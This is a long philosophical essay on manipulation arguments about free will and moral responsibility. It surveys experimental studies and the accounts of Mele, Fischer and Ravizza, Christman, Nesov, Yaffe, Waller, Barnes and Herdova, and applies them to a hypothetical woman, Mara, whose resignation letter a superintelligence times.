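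Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in an earlier experiment, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise. The average score was below the midpoint only when someone manipulated the man directly and on purpose, as in Case 1. People gave significantly different scores to all four cases, though Pereboom says we have no good reason to do so. They also excused a man less when a brain tumour replaced the manipulator. This is evidence against Pereboom's expectation that readers will react to a machine nobody designed as they do to the neuroscientists, although a tumour is a more familiar cause than a machine that appeared from nowhere.

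#### Arranged circumstances

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), studied manipulators who changed only the circumstances, so their work is relevant to an arranger in a way that experiments with drugs and brain devices mostly are not. In their main story, a government causes a food shortage, and hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal food and kill people. In one version, the government causes the shortage on purpose so that the workers will attack. In the other, it destroys farm machinery and food stores by mistake. The workers don't know the government's intentions in either version.

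Of the 78 people in the first study, those who read about the planned shortage blamed the workers less than those who read about the accidental one. Their average ratings were 4.35 and 5.32, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. A study of 300 people using four different stories found a similar gap, with ratings of 4.20 and 5.15. Some of these participants also rated how far the situation itself had caused the act, and this rating did not depend on whether anybody had intended the situation. So people do not seem to have blamed the workers less because they imagined a worse famine. Phillips and Shaw think people saw the planner as controlling the workers, and that this causal judgement explains the lower blame.

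In another study, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack on a village called Shaki, where the news had reported a surplus of food. The workers attacked either Shaki or a different village, Nobi, on the other side of the country. People blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the village the government had chosen (3.89 against 4.27, or 0.22 standard deviations), but blamed the government about equally in both versions. Phillips and Shaw take this to show that manipulation reduces blame only if the act matches the plan. But the workers had heard that there was food in Shaki and had been told nothing about Nobi, so attacking Nobi may have seemed harder to excuse for that reason.

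De Marco and Cyr note that nobody in these stories undergoes a radical change of character, so the results may not apply to victims like Nelida. For the same reason, the results are more useful for thinking about Mara, whose character the arranger does not change.

#### One victim or everyone

Latham and Tierney suggest that people excuse Plum partly because he is the only one the neuroscientists manipulate, whereas determinism affects everyone. In *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, they report that people judged a manipulated person significantly less free (an average rating of 4.47 versus 5.58) and less morally responsible (5.19 versus 5.76) when only some people were manipulated than when everyone was. Moore denies that the number of victims matters. He imagines billions of manipulators with one victim each, and thinks that nobody in such a world would seem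 responsible.

*Freedom, moral responsibility, and the failure of universal defeat* (Latham, Tierney and Varga 2023) extended this to stories in which the manipulator does not intend the outcome. The number of victims affected people's judgements in these stories too. Whether the manipulator intended the outcome changed the size of this effect for judgements about free will, but not for judgements about responsibility.

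In *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, Latham and Tierney defend P. F. Strawson's compatibilism, on which to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment. They argue from the fact that Plum's manipulation affects one person, while determinism would affect everyone. We can stop resenting Plum without changing our other relationships, but if we stopped resenting everyone, we would lose the practice of holding people responsible. An incompatibilist could change the story so that neuroscientists manipulate everyone, but Latham and Tierney think it is then no longer clear that the victims aren't responsible. Imagining a world where determinism applies to only one person doesn't help the incompatibilist either, because no conclusion follows about a world where it applies to all of us.

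The experimental result fits this defence, but it would be odd if Plum deserved less blame because other people were not manipulated. A hard-liner can say that people's judgements here depend on something irrelevant to what Plum deserves, so we should distrust the urge to excuse him in Case 1. Latham and Tierney's Strawsonian says instead that the number of victims does matter, because responsibility depends on our practices. These explanations conflict, but on either one, people's reaction to a lone victim is weaker evidence against compatibilism than Pereboom needs. The incompatibilist's best answer is that people who blame a manipulated person when everyone else is manipulated too have not thought hard enough about where that person's decisions come from.

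### Mara on the hard line

On the hard line, Mara's resignation is fully her own. She read an honest letter, thought about it and made a decision she endorses. The arranger's reasons for choosing that evening do not change this. In the version where she leaks a client's file, she is to blame for the leak. McKenna's method gives the same result. If a colleague who leaked a file after hearing the same news by chance might be to blame, then so might Mara, and anyone undecided about the colleague should be equally undecided about her.

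Blaming Mara would not excuse the arranger. People in Phillips and Shaw's study of the two villages blamed the government about equally whether they blamed the workers more or less, so they did not treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. The hard line also does not imply that having one's circumstances arranged is harmless, since a hard-liner can say Mara has lost some autonomy even though she is fully responsible.

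The hard line is easier to take about Mara than about Nelida, because Mara brings her own values to the decision. It is harder to take in the version where the arranger has picked Mara's teachers, books and friends since childhood. Frankfurt would still hold her responsible, since he thinks it makes no difference whether someone planned a person's formative circumstances. Someone who accepts the hard line only when the arranger sets up a single evening needs another reason to excuse her in this version.

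Jeppsson's argument implies that telling people about an arrangement might make them less responsible for what they do. Jeppsson grants, for the sake of argument, that people who knew exactly what they were going to do might be unable to deliberate, and would then not be responsible because they were no longer really agents. In the version where the letter says that the arranger predicted Mara's resignation, the statement might make her stop weighing her reasons and simply go along with the prediction. She would then have an excuse that she lacks when the arranger keeps its plan secret. If she still asks herself whether she wants to teach, the statement gives her no excuse.

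Turyn's account could excuse Mara on some evenings. Turyn thinks severe stress can mask a person's ability to judge what to say to others, so an arranger that waits until Mara is exhausted to send the news may be taking advantage of that effect. But she would be just as exhausted if the same news had come by accident that evening.

The experiments suggest that many people would take something close to the hard line about the leak, but would blame Mara a little less than her colleague. When planners in these studies changed only the circumstances, people typically lowered their ratings of the person who did the harm by about a third of a point to one point. But those planners imposed a hardship or a threat, such as hunger or scalding coffee, while Mara's arranger gives her true news that she is free to ignore. The studies also did not compare cases where a planner picks one of many possible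 situations, knowing what a particular person would do in each, with cases where the same situation arises by chance. A direct test would give two groups the same story about the leak, with the news arriving on the same evening, and tell only one group that a superintelligence had chosen the evening.

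## Accounts on which a person's history matters

Frankfurt thought that if a person fully stands behind what she does, how she came to be that way makes no difference to her responsibility. But many other compatibilists think that past manipulation can excuse someone even if nothing is wrong with her when she acts.

### Chuck and Sweet Sally

The main evidence for these accounts comes from Mele's descriptions of two killers. One of them, Chuck, enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, though not wholeheartedly. He freely set out to become wholehearted about it, and about bullying vulnerable people, and he succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man named Don.

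Sweet Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Her character rules out even a desire to do anyone serious harm. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values that conflict with Chuck's and implants his, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant, and the desire surprises her. She thinks it over and finds that it fits everything she now values. She sees no good reason to hold back as long as she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon.

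De Marco and Cyr expect many people to judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. Yet the two are very similar at the time of the killings. Both want to kill and endorse that desire, and Sally can recognise and weigh reasons about as well as Chuck can. If both judgments are right, responsibility must depend on something besides a person's psychology when she acts.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses "externalism" for the view that someone can be responsible for an act even though she would not have been if she had reached exactly the same psychological condition in another way. Internalists, such as Frankfurt and Gary Watson, deny this.

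An internalist who wanted to excuse Sally could point to a present difference between her and Chuck, such as her memories of being kind or her surprise at her desire. But surprise hardly seems enough to excuse a murder, and the psychologists could have replaced her memories too. It is simpler for internalists to accept that she is responsible, as Frankfurt would.

Sally's case is a problem for libertarians as well as compatibilists. De Marco and Cyr point out that similar cases arise when the victim's decisions are not determined, and Mele argues that incompatibilists who believe in moral responsibility should be externalists too. A libertarian who wants to excuse Sally therefore has to explain which facts about her past excuse her.

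### Natalie and the storm

One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's control over her own mind. People can examine their values and then endorse, keep or change them. Sally had no chance to do this before the psychologists gave her Chuck's values, and by the next morning she could judge those values only by their own standards.

This explanation doesn't depend on the psychologists' intentions, so it also covers natural force cases. Natalie is as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably want to excuse Natalie, and a bypassing account gives the same reason for excusing both.

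But bypassing is not enough to excuse someone. McKenna says that bad digestion, a quick rise in blood sugar or an unexpected remark about one's abusive father can affect a decision without making the person less free. In Mele's example, subliminal messages give Carl urges to snack, but he can easily resist them and still seems responsible for what he eats. So a historical account has to specify which changes matter, or what sort of past responsibility requires.

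### Mele's negative condition

In 1995 Mele proposed that, roughly, a person does not have a value autonomously if she acquired it through bypassing that she did not arrange herself and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. De Marco points out in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (2022) that this account does not yet give a condition on responsible action, because someone who can't get rid of a desire may still be able to refrain from acting on it.

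Mele's later condition does concern action. He holds that a person is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years before the change, his values kept him from acquiring even a desire to perform an act of that kind.
2. He was morally responsible for having held such values for so long.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the act attracted him.
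4. Because of the change, either he is able to act otherwise only thanks to new values that are radically unlike the ones he lost, or his new values leave him unable to act otherwise, at least in the way that Martin Luther was.

Luther supposedly said that he could do no other than protest. Daniel Dennett thinks he meant that he saw his situation too clearly to act differently, although his reasoning was working perfectly. The new Sally might be unable, in this sense, to spare George.

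Sally meets the whole condition if she was responsible for her earlier kindness, for example because she had worked hard to become kind. Mele intends his view to cover cases without a manipulator, so De Marco states it using "bypassing" instead of "manipulation". On this wording, Natalie has the same excuse as Sally.

Mele's condition is negative, in that it requires people to lack a certain kind of past but doesn't require them to have any past at all. He considers two imaginary beings. Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs and values that she can shed at will. A "minuteling" is a cloned body that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a normal adult's psychology, including false memories. It lives for at most a minute, during which it might have to make a moral decision. Mele does not know whether Athena is possible or whether a minuteling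 would be responsible for its decision. But if any such being could be responsible for the first thing it did, responsibility would not require a history of earlier actions.

The condition is also only a test for excusing people. Even if it doesn't excuse Mara, she may not be to blame, because she could lack responsibility for another reason.

### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza require that the person has made the mechanism behind the act her own, which they call taking responsibility for the mechanism. She must see her choices as having effects and herself as a fair target for praise and resentment, and she must have based these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. Children normally get that evidence by seeing what their actions lead to and how other people respond.

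Sally took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation as she grew up. To excuse her, Fischer and Ravizza need to say that the murder came from a different mechanism, which she has not made her own. They then need a way to tell one mechanism from another, since Sally weighs reasons much as she always did and only her values have changed. If new values are enough to make a new mechanism, a sincere religious conversion might produce one too, and converts would then briefly lose responsibility for what they did.

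Mele doubts that it matters how people acquire their view of themselves. He imagines Phil, a generous man who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for praise or resentment. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief without drawing on any of his experience. The next morning Phil spends several hours helping build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Phil did not base his new belief on evidence, but Mele thinks it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil deserves no credit.

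Phil was already a problem for the account before the surgery. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000) discusses an earlier version of him, a committed hard determinist who regards moral responsibility as a useful myth but does not think of himself as out of control. If responsibility depends on seeing oneself as a fair target for blame, such a person could apparently escape blame by sincerely holding a philosophical theory.

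In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that history matters, but he still defends the positive approach, which requires a history of the right kind. They disagree mostly about beings like Athena. An ordinary adult has acted before and learned from the results, so she will usually satisfy both Fischer and Ravizza's condition and Mele's unless somebody or something has interfered with her mind.

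### Authentic upbringing

All children get their first values before they can assess any. If people's values were their own only after they had examined them by standards that were already their own, nobody could ever have values of their own. Haji and Cuypers address this problem in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), where they ask when the motives behind an act are authentic, meaning truly the person's own. They try to distinguish education from indoctrination, and manipulation that undermines responsibility from mere causation.

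On their account, a small child's first values are authentic if they allow her to grow into an adult who is responsible for what she does. Her upbringing must therefore give her whatever beliefs and motives such an adult needs, presumably including some grasp of right and wrong. It must not instil anything, or use any method, that would prevent her from being responsible later. Parents can teach a child to be honest, but they would fail this test if they trained her so thoroughly in obedience that she could never question an order. Once she has grown up, new values are authentic only if she acquires them in ways that don't bypass her capacity to assess them.

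Mele reports that, according to Haji, a person can be responsible without having a past, but anyone who has a past must have had the right sort. McKenna's requirement for small children is weaker. He suggests that only the content of their first values matters, because how they acquire those values is luck in any case.

Mele answers with the case of Mickey, a kind little boy who is only just old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Although Mickey was not responsible for his earlier kindness, he had gained a little control over what he valued by learning from some of the consequences of his behaviour, and Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him now. Mele's four-part condition does not cover Mickey, who has not had time to become responsible for a long-standing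 set of values, so Mele allows that a person's history can provide an excuse that the condition misses.

### Christman's test

John Christman asks how the person herself would react to the way she came by a desire or value. His accounts concern autonomy, which he distinguishes from moral responsibility. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original 1991 version, in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

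Christman's 2009 version applies to a person's basic values and commitments. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out its conditions. The person must be competent to act on the value and able to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that she would not feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how she came to have it. Nothing may distort this imagined reflection. Someone is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

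Christman's two versions treat Sally differently. His 1991 test is whether she would have resisted the operation, and the kind Sally who went to bed that night surely would have. His 2009 test is how she would feel about her values on reflection, and the woman who now has those values might learn about the psychologists and not mind. Christman could reply that the operation distorts her reflection. He could also say that a sudden desire to murder does not fit the story of a life like hers, whatever she now thinks. To defend the first reply, he would have to explain why Chuck's values distort Sally's reflection but not Chuck's own. If he gave the second, Sally's own view of her values would no longer settle the matter.

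Quante objects that Christman does not make clear how much alienation undermines autonomy. If any reservation about a value counts, hardly anyone is autonomous, and Christman wanted to avoid such a demanding standard. If alienation counts only when it leaves someone without a minimally settled sense of who she is, the test is too easy to pass. Many people dislike something about themselves without losing that sense of who they are, and Quante thinks Christman's account handles these middle cases badly.

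### Liu's machine

Xiaofei Liu thinks natural force cases are a problem for bypassing accounts, although philosophers have usually taken such cases to support these accounts. In his version of Pereboom's machine case, the machine sends out radio signals at random that act on Plum's senses throughout his life, shaping his character and prompting particular thoughts. Plum nevertheless thinks much like an ordinary person, meets every compatibilist condition, and kills White.

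If a bypassing theorist excuses Plum in the machine case because the signals bypassed his control over his mind, Liu argues that the same must be true of everyone in a deterministic world, and compatibilism is false. If the theorist holds Plum responsible, Liu replaces the machine with a manipulator who sends the same signals. The theorist must then hold Plum responsible in this case too, which is a hard-line reply. Liu thinks that Plum is responsible in the machine case, and that only the presence of a manipulator could make a difference.

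De Marco replies that Liu's argument works only if its description of the case changes partway through. If the signals suddenly replace Plum's values, so that he now wants to do something he previously couldn't have wanted, he is not responsible under Mele's condition. But determinism doesn't have a similar effect on everyone, since people in a deterministic world can still assess their values and often do. If the signals only prompt Plum, as a friend's provoking words might, De Marco would hold him responsible, even if a manipulator had sent the signals. He doubts that this reply is hard to accept.

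Many possible signals fall between these extremes. De Marco suggests that in such cases Plum may be partly responsible, and that he is less responsible the more severe the change. Plum may later become fully responsible for acting on the new values, once he has had time to shed them, learn to resist them or fit them in with the rest of what he cares about.

De Marco's reply seems to defeat the dilemma, because Liu's two conclusions rely on different assumptions about the same signals. But De Marco finds one variation much harder, in which a manipulator mildly influences Plum throughout his life until Plum kills White. De Marco is not sure what people would think of this case. Plum can be described as a man whom somebody steered towards murder from the start or, just as accurately, as a man who made a long series of choices, each under his own control, and ended up a murderer. De Marco adds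 that marketing and product design already influence people in this way on a smaller scale.

### No excuse for Ernie

Bypassing accounts excuse Sally and Natalie but not Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any values to replace. In Mele's second universe, an Ernie conceived in the ordinary way acquires the same values through the same experiences, so an account based only on how people acquire their values has to treat the two Ernies alike.

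De Marco and Cyr regard this as a drawback, since many people want to excuse Diana's Ernie, or at least blame him less than his ordinary double. Fischer, who is inclined to hold Ernie responsible, accepts the result. A historical account therefore usually combines a soft-line reply about Sally with a hard-line reply about Ernie. This combination will satisfy compatibilists who feel little urge to excuse Ernie, but anyone who thinks he is as blameless as Sally will find that the account leaves out something that matters.

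### Mara's history

A single well-timed letter does not bypass Mara's values or her deliberation. She reads it and compares teaching with the law, using values she already has and a way of deliberating that she made her own long ago. The same is true if she leaks a client's file after hearing true news. Mele, Fischer and Ravizza, and Haji and Cuypers do not excuse her in either case. They would judge her the same way if the letter or the news had reached her by chance.

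An arranger who has only one evening could hardly trigger Mele's condition. If Mara's values ruled out wanting to leak the file, the arranger could not get her to leak it on any evening while she kept those values. The arranger would first have to change them, perhaps by leading her to witness something terrible. It is unclear whether this would count as bypassing, because a person can still be responding to what she saw when the experience overturns her values.

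The next table covers the basic story and four harder versions. Christman's column concerns whether Mara's wish to teach is autonomous, and the other columns concern whether she has an excuse.

| Version | Mele | Fischer and Ravizza | Haji and Cuypers | Christman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One well-timed letter | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse | Autonomous, unless she would reject the wish because of how it arose |
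| A childhood of selected experiences | No excuse | No excuse, if she learned that her choices matter and that others may hold her to account | An excuse if the selection left her unable to assess her values | Depends on how she would react to the selection |
| Evenings picked because she is tired | No excuse | An excuse only if she is too tired to respond to reasons | An excuse only if tiredness puts her judgement out of action | Depends on what she would think when rested |
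| A thousand small selections that end in values she once rejected | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse, if she could assess each change | Unclear |
| An arrangement she would repudiate | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse | Not autonomous, if she would repudiate the wish to teach as well |

An arranger that picks a child's teachers, books and friends does what parents do, but with far better foresight. It replaces no earlier values, so Mele's condition does not apply. The child can also learn from selected experiences that her choices matter and that other people hold her to account. Haji and Cuypers look at the upbringing itself, so they can condemn some selected childhoods. If the arranger kept away every person and book that might have taught Mara to question what she heard, she might have an excuse as an adult. But she would have the same excuse if her parents had done this, or if she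 had happened to grow up somewhere without them. Schlosser would excuse Mara whenever the arranger had picked all her formative experiences to fit its plan. Historical accounts support him only if the selection also damaged her capacity to judge for herself.

Tiredness might make the law seem a little duller to Mara, in which case it is no different from bad digestion or low blood sugar, and she stays responsible. Or it might leave her unable to think about what she is giving up. She might then have an excuse for resigning that evening, but it would come from her condition at the time and not from her history. Christman's original test is stricter. The new desire fails it if factors that inhibit self-reflection explain why she didn't resist that desire. His later test depends on how she would see her wish to teach in a variety of conditions, including after a good night's sleep. If an arranger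 used exhaustion to produce a wish that she would reject the next morning, the wish would fail both tests.

The version with a thousand small selections is the hardest for these accounts. Suppose Mara's loyalty to the law stands at 100 points and each selection lowers it by a tenth of a point. After a thousand selections she has none left, as much as Sally lost in one night, and she holds values she once rejected. Mele's condition applies only to sudden and radical changes, and no single step in Mara's case is sudden or radical. De Marco's case of a lifetime of mild manipulation has the same structure, and his reasons for holding Plum responsible apply to Mara too. She could have noticed and resisted each change, and people whose circumstances nobody arranges also gradually come to hold values that would have appalled them at twenty.

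This defence depends on how fast the selections come. De Marco grants that if many mild influences add up quickly, leaving a person no opportunity to shed or resist the new attitudes, the case is closer to Sally's. A bypassing account therefore gives grounds for condemning an arranger that rushes Mara through a thousand selections in a month, and for excusing her when she acts on the result, but it gives little basis for objecting to an arranger that takes thirty years.

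The result of Christman's test is uncertain because it depends on how Mara would describe her past. She would probably have seen nothing to resist in a good book or a new friend if she had considered each selection separately, but she might have resisted from the start if she had considered the whole series and known where it led. Christman's later version requires an adequate description of the process, and a description that left out where the series led seems inadequate. But a young lawyer's horror at the teacher she will become might only show that she hasn't yet learned what the teacher knows.

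In the last version, Mara learns about the arrangement and repudiates it. Of these philosophers, only Christman thinks her reaction matters in itself. Her wish to teach fails his test only if she is alienated from it, meaning that she comes to feel it has no place in her own life. Anger at the superintelligence is not enough, because she could be furious with it and still love teaching.

Christman's test protects people more than the others here, but a capable arranger could take it into account. The superintelligence can predict how Mara would react both to the letter and to learning the truth, so it could choose a path on which she would be content with both. Such paths might be rare, since her contentment would have to survive reflection in many different circumstances, but Christman's conditions don't prevent anyone from selecting one.

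### Nesov's possible histories

These accounts concern Mara's actual past. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposes looking at the other lives she could have led. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he argues that a superintelligence doesn't take away people's agency just by knowing or even carrying out their actions, any more than the laws of physics do. But different events would lead the same person to very different decisions, and a superintelligence could exploit this to fundamentally change someone.

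Nesov therefore considers all of a person's possible histories, covering every influence she might meet. Where she ends up in any one history depends on what happens to her in it, but the whole collection does not depend on what actually happens, and Nesov says that the person herself determines it. Some histories are not legitimate guides to her decisions, such as those in which something rewrites her brain. Others contain no superintelligence or extremely skilled swindlers, or contain only mild and benign help with thinking. Nesov proposes that her decisions across these other histories together settle what counts as her own decision. A superintelligence could not influence the result without making the histories illegitimate.

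If Mara's possible histories differ only in the evening on which the letter comes by chance, she resigns in 5% of them and stays a lawyer in the rest. The arranger makes her resignation certain, but her actual past can be the same as if the letter had come that evening by chance, so Mele's condition and the other historical conditions cannot be used to distinguish the two cases. Nesov's collection does contain the information needed to distinguish them. But it also contains a history in which the post happened to be slow, and Mara read the same letter on the same evening and resigned. If a decision is hers whenever it occurs in some legitimate history, the arranged resignation is hers. If a decision must be typical of those histories to be hers, the arranged resignation isn't hers, but neither is any other decision that she would make only on an unusual evening, even when nobody arranged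 it.

Nesov does not choose between these rules. He concedes that it is "subject to interpretation" which histories are legitimate, which options they contain and how to combine their results. He wants the person's own decisions within the histories to settle most of these questions, so that the histories and the standard for judging them eventually agree.

Somebody must still decide which histories to consult first, and that choice could affect the answer. Mara may judge advice from a helpful AI to be harmless in histories where she grows up with it, and a corrupting influence in histories where she doesn't. In each case, she would then count histories of the kind she grew up in and exclude the others. Nesov also allows that the histories might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination. The arranger might then itself decide which of Mara's possible lives count as free of its influence.

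Readers had raised a related objection to Nesov's earlier post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*. One argued that a superintelligence could control the context of every choice so that people always decided as it wanted. Another compared the superintelligence to a cook, who clearly controls whether water boils without directing each exchange of heat inside the kettle. Nesov replied that a person who is manipulated strongly enough is no longer present, so the outcome doesn't show what she would have decided.

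That reply works for Sally, whose old character is gone, but it is much less convincing for Mara, who reads a letter and thinks about it. One reader asked Nesov what exactly is no longer present, and offered an example. To help someone find the best spouse, a superintelligence might make one self-driving car bump into another just when two suitable people were both in the mood to meet. The reader saw this as a fancier version of seating two friends next to each other at dinner, and thought it could count as helping. If Nesov accepts the dinner as part of a legitimate history but rejects the bump, he needs a reason, and the couple's own thoughts and feelings might be the same in both cases.

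## Accounts on which another agent's plan matters

Ernie has no excuse on historical accounts, so a reader who still wants to excuse him is probably reacting to Diana. De Marco and Cyr use the term "manipulator-focused" for several accounts that accommodate this reaction. On these accounts, a person is less responsible for an act, or not responsible at all, because the act fulfils another agent's plan. Natalie has no such excuse because storms have no plans, and philosophers who hold these views often willingly accept that. If Mara has an excuse on the evening she reads the letter, it is probably of this kind.

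### Walden Two

Victims of what Kane calls covert non-constraining control do what they want and feel free, whereas people held by a jailer or threatened by a gunman know that someone is stopping them from doing what they want.

Murray and Lombrozo point out that Kane's version of the manipulation argument involves no neuroscientists. His example comes from *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose planners shape its members' behaviour. The planners arrange children's surroundings and decide which behaviour to reward, so that the children grow up wanting what is good for the community. The planners therefore rarely need to threaten anyone, and the community's founder, Frazier, boasts that its members nearly always do what they want.

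Skinner's citizens are content, endorse their desires and can give reasons for what they do. Compatibilists therefore find it hard to say what these people lack, which is why a libertarian like Kane finds the example useful. The citizens closely resemble the Mara whose teachers, books and friendships an arranger has picked since childhood, but are less like the Mara who receives a single letter. Skinner's planners give people the desires that suit the plan, whereas an arranger who sends one letter has to work with the desires Mara already has. The planners also want cooperative citizens in general, while the arranger wants one particular act.

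A compatibilist could answer Kane by saying that the planners themselves are the problem. Jenann Ismael calls the victim of a manipulator a mere puppet. Samantha Seybold holds that people are not responsible if someone has complete control over everything they do. That condition might cover Skinner's citizens but not a woman who receives one well-timed letter. De Marco and Cyr note that these philosophers rely on an intuitive understanding of what it is to be a puppet or under complete control. Other accounts are more exact about what the manipulator has to do.

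### Yaffe on tracking

In 2003 Gideon Yaffe compared two prisoners. A jailer locks the first in a dark room from a very early age to make him too docile ever to try to overthrow a certain monarch. The second grows up in the same conditions and becomes just as docile, but through misfortune. Yaffe thinks the first prisoner is less free because his jailer tracks how he develops. If he began to respond to reasons differently, the jailer would correct him, whereas nothing would correct the unlucky prisoner. In Yaffe's words, "fewer lives are available" to the manipulated man.

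For Yaffe, the manipulator's power is what counts. He describes a monarch who is determined to prevent any rescue of a prisoner but cannot control his servants well enough to do it, and says that this monarch does not undermine the prisoner's freedom. Yaffe also allows that a robotic tutor might track someone without intending anything. So on his account it would not matter whether a superintelligence had intentions, as long as it reliably corrected Mara whenever she strayed.

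In a deterministic world everyone has only one possible future, so the lives "available" to Mara must be those she would have led if things had gone slightly differently. If chance picks the evening, a small accident could easily mean that she remains a lawyer. A perfect arranger closes off lives in this sense, because if a good day at work spoiled one evening, it would wait for another. But Yaffe is concerned with how manipulators produce a person's pattern of response to reasons, and the arranger did not produce Mara's. His account fits the selected childhood better, especially if the arranger kept adjusting her schools and friendships whenever she began to turn out differently.

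De Marco and Cyr object that a manipulator can die as soon as it has finished, and can then no longer correct its victim. Yet the victim of a dead psychologist seems to have as good an excuse as the victim of a living one. Yaffe could reply that a powerful enough manipulator does its tracking in advance, by planning for everything that might go wrong. That reply would cover Diana, and also an arranger that fixed the delivery date and then shut down.

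The other difficulty comes from Frankfurt's example, in which Black watches Jones and is ready to intervene but never does. Black would succeed if he intervened, so Jones also has fewer lives available to him, but Jones still seems responsible for the murder. De Marco and Cyr suggest adding a condition that the manipulator must actually have intervened.

### Waller on effective intentions

Robyn Repko Waller makes intervention an explicit requirement. On her principle, a person deserves less praise or blame for an act than she otherwise would if three things are true:

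1. Another agent effectively intends that she perform the act.
2. That agent brings the act about by intervening.
3. She did not intentionally get the other agent to have this intention.

The third condition rules out an excuse for someone who, for example, takes a friend to a bar because he knows the friend will goad him into a fight. Waller leaves open what makes an intention effective. On a weak reading, the intended act need only occur because of the intention, even by luck. On a strong reading, the manipulator must also bring the act about intentionally.

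Mara's case meets all three conditions. The arranger intends her to resign, it chooses the evening to make her do so, and she did nothing to cause its interest in her. So she deserves less praise for becoming a teacher, and in the other version less blame for leaking the file, than if the post had been slow. Waller's principle doesn't determine how much less.

On Waller's account, merely failing to act doesn't count as intervening. If Tom sees that the office safe is open and leaves it open because he wants Sam to rob it, Sam is as much to blame as any other thief. Suppose Mara's letter is already due on one of the five suitable evenings, and the arranger notices and leaves it alone. The arranger has then done no more than Tom, and Mara is fully responsible for resigning. If the letter was due a day later and the arranger brought it forward, she is less responsible. This difference is odd,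 because she reads the same words on the same evening in both cases.

Waller defends the principle by comparing two shoplifters. Hanna's mother trained her from childhood to steal, so she often feels the urge, though she can resist it. Anna has hardly ever felt tempted and gives in just once. Waller thinks Hanna deserves much less blame because refraining is harder for her. A small change in the situation would have stopped Anna, but stopping Hanna would have taken a much larger one.

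This is a plausible reason to go easy on Hanna, but it seems to have little to do with her mother's intentions. A girl who picked up the same habit from older children who never gave her a thought would find it just as hard to stop. Difficulty also gives no reason to go easy on Mara. If the letter had come on a randomly chosen evening, she would probably have stayed a lawyer, so a small change would have been enough to stop her. Waller could reply that the arranger would have made up for any small change by choosing another evening. But Black would also have made up for any change in Jones, and Waller agrees that Black's readiness to intervene does not excuse Jones.

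### Barnes on creativity

Eric Christian Barnes thinks manipulation threatens a person's creativity. On his account, a person is fully free only if, in the actual world or a nearby possible one, he acts in a way that his community has not communicated to him. To communicate an act, a member of his community must have the idea of it, intend him to grasp that idea, and do something that passes it on. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes how he develops. Since she planned what Ernie does, he never does anything new in the required sense, while his ordinary double can.

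It is hard to see how anyone could communicate an idea by arranging the atoms in a zygote, as De Marco and Cyr point out. Barnes wants to exclude cases where someone drops a hint or draws a person's attention to a sign that somebody else put up. De Marco and Cyr doubt that a definition could exclude those cases and still include Diana's. They also ask which worlds count as nearby. A world where Diana leaves the zygote alone might seem nearby, and Ernie could act creatively there.

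In Mara's case, much depends on what Barnes means by communicating. The arranger delivered a letter that somebody else wrote, which is a lot like pointing to a sign. If that is not communication, the arranger has communicated nothing to her. Her old teacher may have given her the idea of teaching, but he would have done so whichever evening the letter arrived. In the version with the leak, the arranger shows her a piece of true news, and she comes up on her own with the idea of leaking the file. Barnes would then have to call the leak creative, although the arranger planned it. If he widens the definition of communication to include Diana's work on the zygote, the arranger's choice of news probably counts too, and the leak is no longer Mara's own idea in his sense.

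Even then, Barnes requires only one nearby world in which she does something nobody communicated to her. An arranger that uses only a single letter leaves many such worlds. On one of the other 95 evenings, she might have stayed a lawyer and started a free clinic that no one had suggested. An arranger that had planned every step of her life since childhood would leave far fewer.

### Herdova on being a tool

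Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool, and that being a tool can remove a person's freedom or responsibility, or at least greatly reduce it. She lists six marks that tools typically have, without defining a tool exactly, and says that enough of these marks together make one person the tool of another. The table applies them to Mara and the single letter.

| Herdova's mark | Whether it fits Mara |
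|---|---|
| The user intentionally, secretly and without consent ensures that the person acts in certain ways, and does more than stand by | Yes, except for the secrecy when the letter includes a statement of the plan |
| The user has a stake in the person's acting that way | Yes |
| Without the user's intentional work, the person would not have acted that way or had the same psychology | Only in part: she would probably have stayed a lawyer, but with the same psychology |
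| If the user had wanted something else, the person would have done that instead | Only if she would do it on some available evening |
| The user bypasses the person's reason, or creates a situation where it recommends only one act, or gives the person exactly the reasoning powers that suit the user | Perhaps, because of the situation |
| The person has no comparable influence over the user | Yes |

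Mara has most of the marks, so Herdova's account is promising for anyone who thinks the arranger wrongs her by using her. The fifth mark is especially relevant because it covers people whose minds nobody has altered. Someone who uses another person can put them in a situation where only one course of action is reasonable.

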